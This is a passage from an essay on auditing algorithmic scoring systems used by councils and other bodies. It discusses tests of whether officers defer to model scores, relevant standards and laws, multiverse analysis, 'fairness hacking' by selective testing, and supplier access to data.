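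Checking which files the officers overrode gives a little more information. If all four were among the 120 files on which every version agreed, the officers were probably correcting facts. If all four were among the 80 on which the versions disagreed, the override rate there was 5 per cent, and the officers may have been weighing the values differently. A much higher rate wouldn't prove good oversight either, since an officer who dislikes the council's priorities may override the model constantly.

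To separate agreement from deference, the auditor has to find out what officers would decide without the score. She can take closed files, remove the names and divide them at random into two halves. Officers who haven't seen the files before then decide one half with the score and the other without it. If they depart from the model's answer in 3 per cent of files with the score and 20 per cent without it, some of their agreement with the model comes from seeing the score. This doesn't show that the score misled them, because an accurate estimate of risk is a good reason to change a decision. But where a different threshold would change the model's answer, an officer who follows the score is also following the supplier's choice of threshold.

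The second test is to show officers one of two rival scores at random. Lee and colleagues did this with admissions officers, whose decisions hardly changed. Combining the two tests would help show whether such officers ignore the scores or rely on them but discount small differences.

| How officers use the score | Do decisions change without it? | Do decisions change with a rival score? |
|---|---|---|
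| They judge for themselves | No | No |
| They rely on it but discount small differences | Yes | Only if the gap is wide |
| They follow whatever they see | Yes | Yes |

Both tests suit open choices because neither requires a correct answer, but they need many files. If the auditor split the 80 changeable files into two groups of 40, chance alone could produce a difference of about 20 percentage points. She would need to pool several years of cases or have several officers decide each file. She should also look at officers individually, since opposite reactions cancel out in an average.

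### When it is acceptable to vary the score

The test without scores can use closed files, so no household's home depends on it. A test on live cases is more realistic but harder to justify, because some people will get a less favourable score than they might have had. Lee and colleagues thought their design acceptable because neither model was known to be inferior, no score led automatically to a result, and trained staff read every application. An ethics board approved the study, and senior admissions staff helped plan it.

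Even these conditions required judgement. The second model did slightly better in validation tests, but it used older data and might have become less accurate over time, so the researchers treated the two as equally defensible. On average, the second model also scored applicants who were the first in their family to attend university about half a decile higher than the first model did. The researchers found no sign that this changed who got in, but they accept that individuals who received the less favourable score bore "a real consequence of the design".

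A housing office should meet at least the same conditions and be even more cautious, because its officers may follow a score more closely than the admissions officers did. If they do, the random draw would decide who gets urgent help. A sensible audit would start with closed files and move to live ones only if the first results show little deference to the score. However, officers who know that nothing is at stake may read closed files more carefully than they read live ones on a busy afternoon. Mökander and Axente similarly point out that auditors often assume a test setting is close enough to real use.

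### Current standards

Existing standards cover parts of this procedure. Under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to document their key design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the system is designed to optimise. This information would fill several columns of the register. But the annex doesn't require developers to rerun cases under the alternatives, and for most high-risk uses the developer assesses its own compliance. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets out how organisations should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify those organisations, but an organisation could manage its documents perfectly and still let a supplier set the threshold.

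Since 2023, employers in New York City have needed a recent independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, and the auditor doesn't have to ask what the tool predicts or how another defensible version would have ranked the same people.

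Compliance has also been poor. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, though the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement was ineffective. City officials had found one apparent breach among 32 companies, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones.

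Multiverse analysis is rare even among researchers in computational social science, according to Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Making Uncertainty Visible*. They attribute this to the computing power needed to run so many versions and to an exaggerated fear that the code is hard to write. They suggest concentrating on a small set of important combinations. A council with 12 versions of a simple model would need little computing power, but one that uses a large language model might have to pay for every rerun.

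### Whose range, and whose versions

The figure of 300 changeable cases depends on which versions the auditor accepts as defensible. Adding a version can raise that number but never lower it. A supplier who wants the system to look stable will therefore propose versions that barely differ, while a critic can make any system look arbitrary by adding unreasonable ones. Linde and colleagues describe a dispute over a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, in which the sociologist Katrin Auspurg objected that most of the combinations were inferior and obscured the valid ones.

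Rewolinski and colleagues allow more defensible options to carry more weight, but somebody has to choose the weights. Linde and colleagues propose that researchers fix the versions before seeing any results and that independent experts reject the implausible ones. For a council, those experts should include housing applicants and councillors as well as statisticians, because whether illness is a defensible target isn't a statistical question. Their agreement would make the range easier to defend but wouldn't prove it right. They may all overlook the same problem, and 700 stable cases could all depend on an assumption that no version changed, such as how assessors score need.

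Selective reporting can also hide how much a fairness score depends on the way a model is tested. In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues kept each model the same and varied only how they tested it, for instance by merging all minorities into one group, excluding small groups or using data from a single city. By choosing among 28 ways to test, they could move the fairness score by at least 0.9 for about 95 per cent of the models. They call doing this deliberately "fairness hacking". They advise against using some of these tests, but an auditor who accepts a single figure from a supplier can't tell which test produced it. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing all the results and warn against using the method to pick the version with the best score.

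The results should also include versions that fail to run. When Linde and colleagues repeated a study of German politicians' speeches with different language models, one model returned no usable answer for more than half of the text, and the missing answers weren't spread evenly across the parties. If a version of the housing model fails mostly on files with missing documents, leaving out those files would make the system look more stable than it is for the households that struggle most with paperwork.

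These tests require access to the old files, the training data and the means to retrain the model. SCHUFA and the Metropolitan Police kept the weights behind their scores secret. If privacy law prevents access, the organisation can run the auditor's tests itself, as Amsterdam did for journalists. An auditor with access only to the finished program can still enter invented households and see how the scores change, but she can't switch the target or the training data.

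A council's power to insist on access is greatest before it buys, so the contract should require the supplier to keep a register, store old versions and rerun cases on request. If the supplier still refuses access, the auditor should state which choices she could not check and roughly how many households they might affect. She should not certify the system on its accuracy alone.
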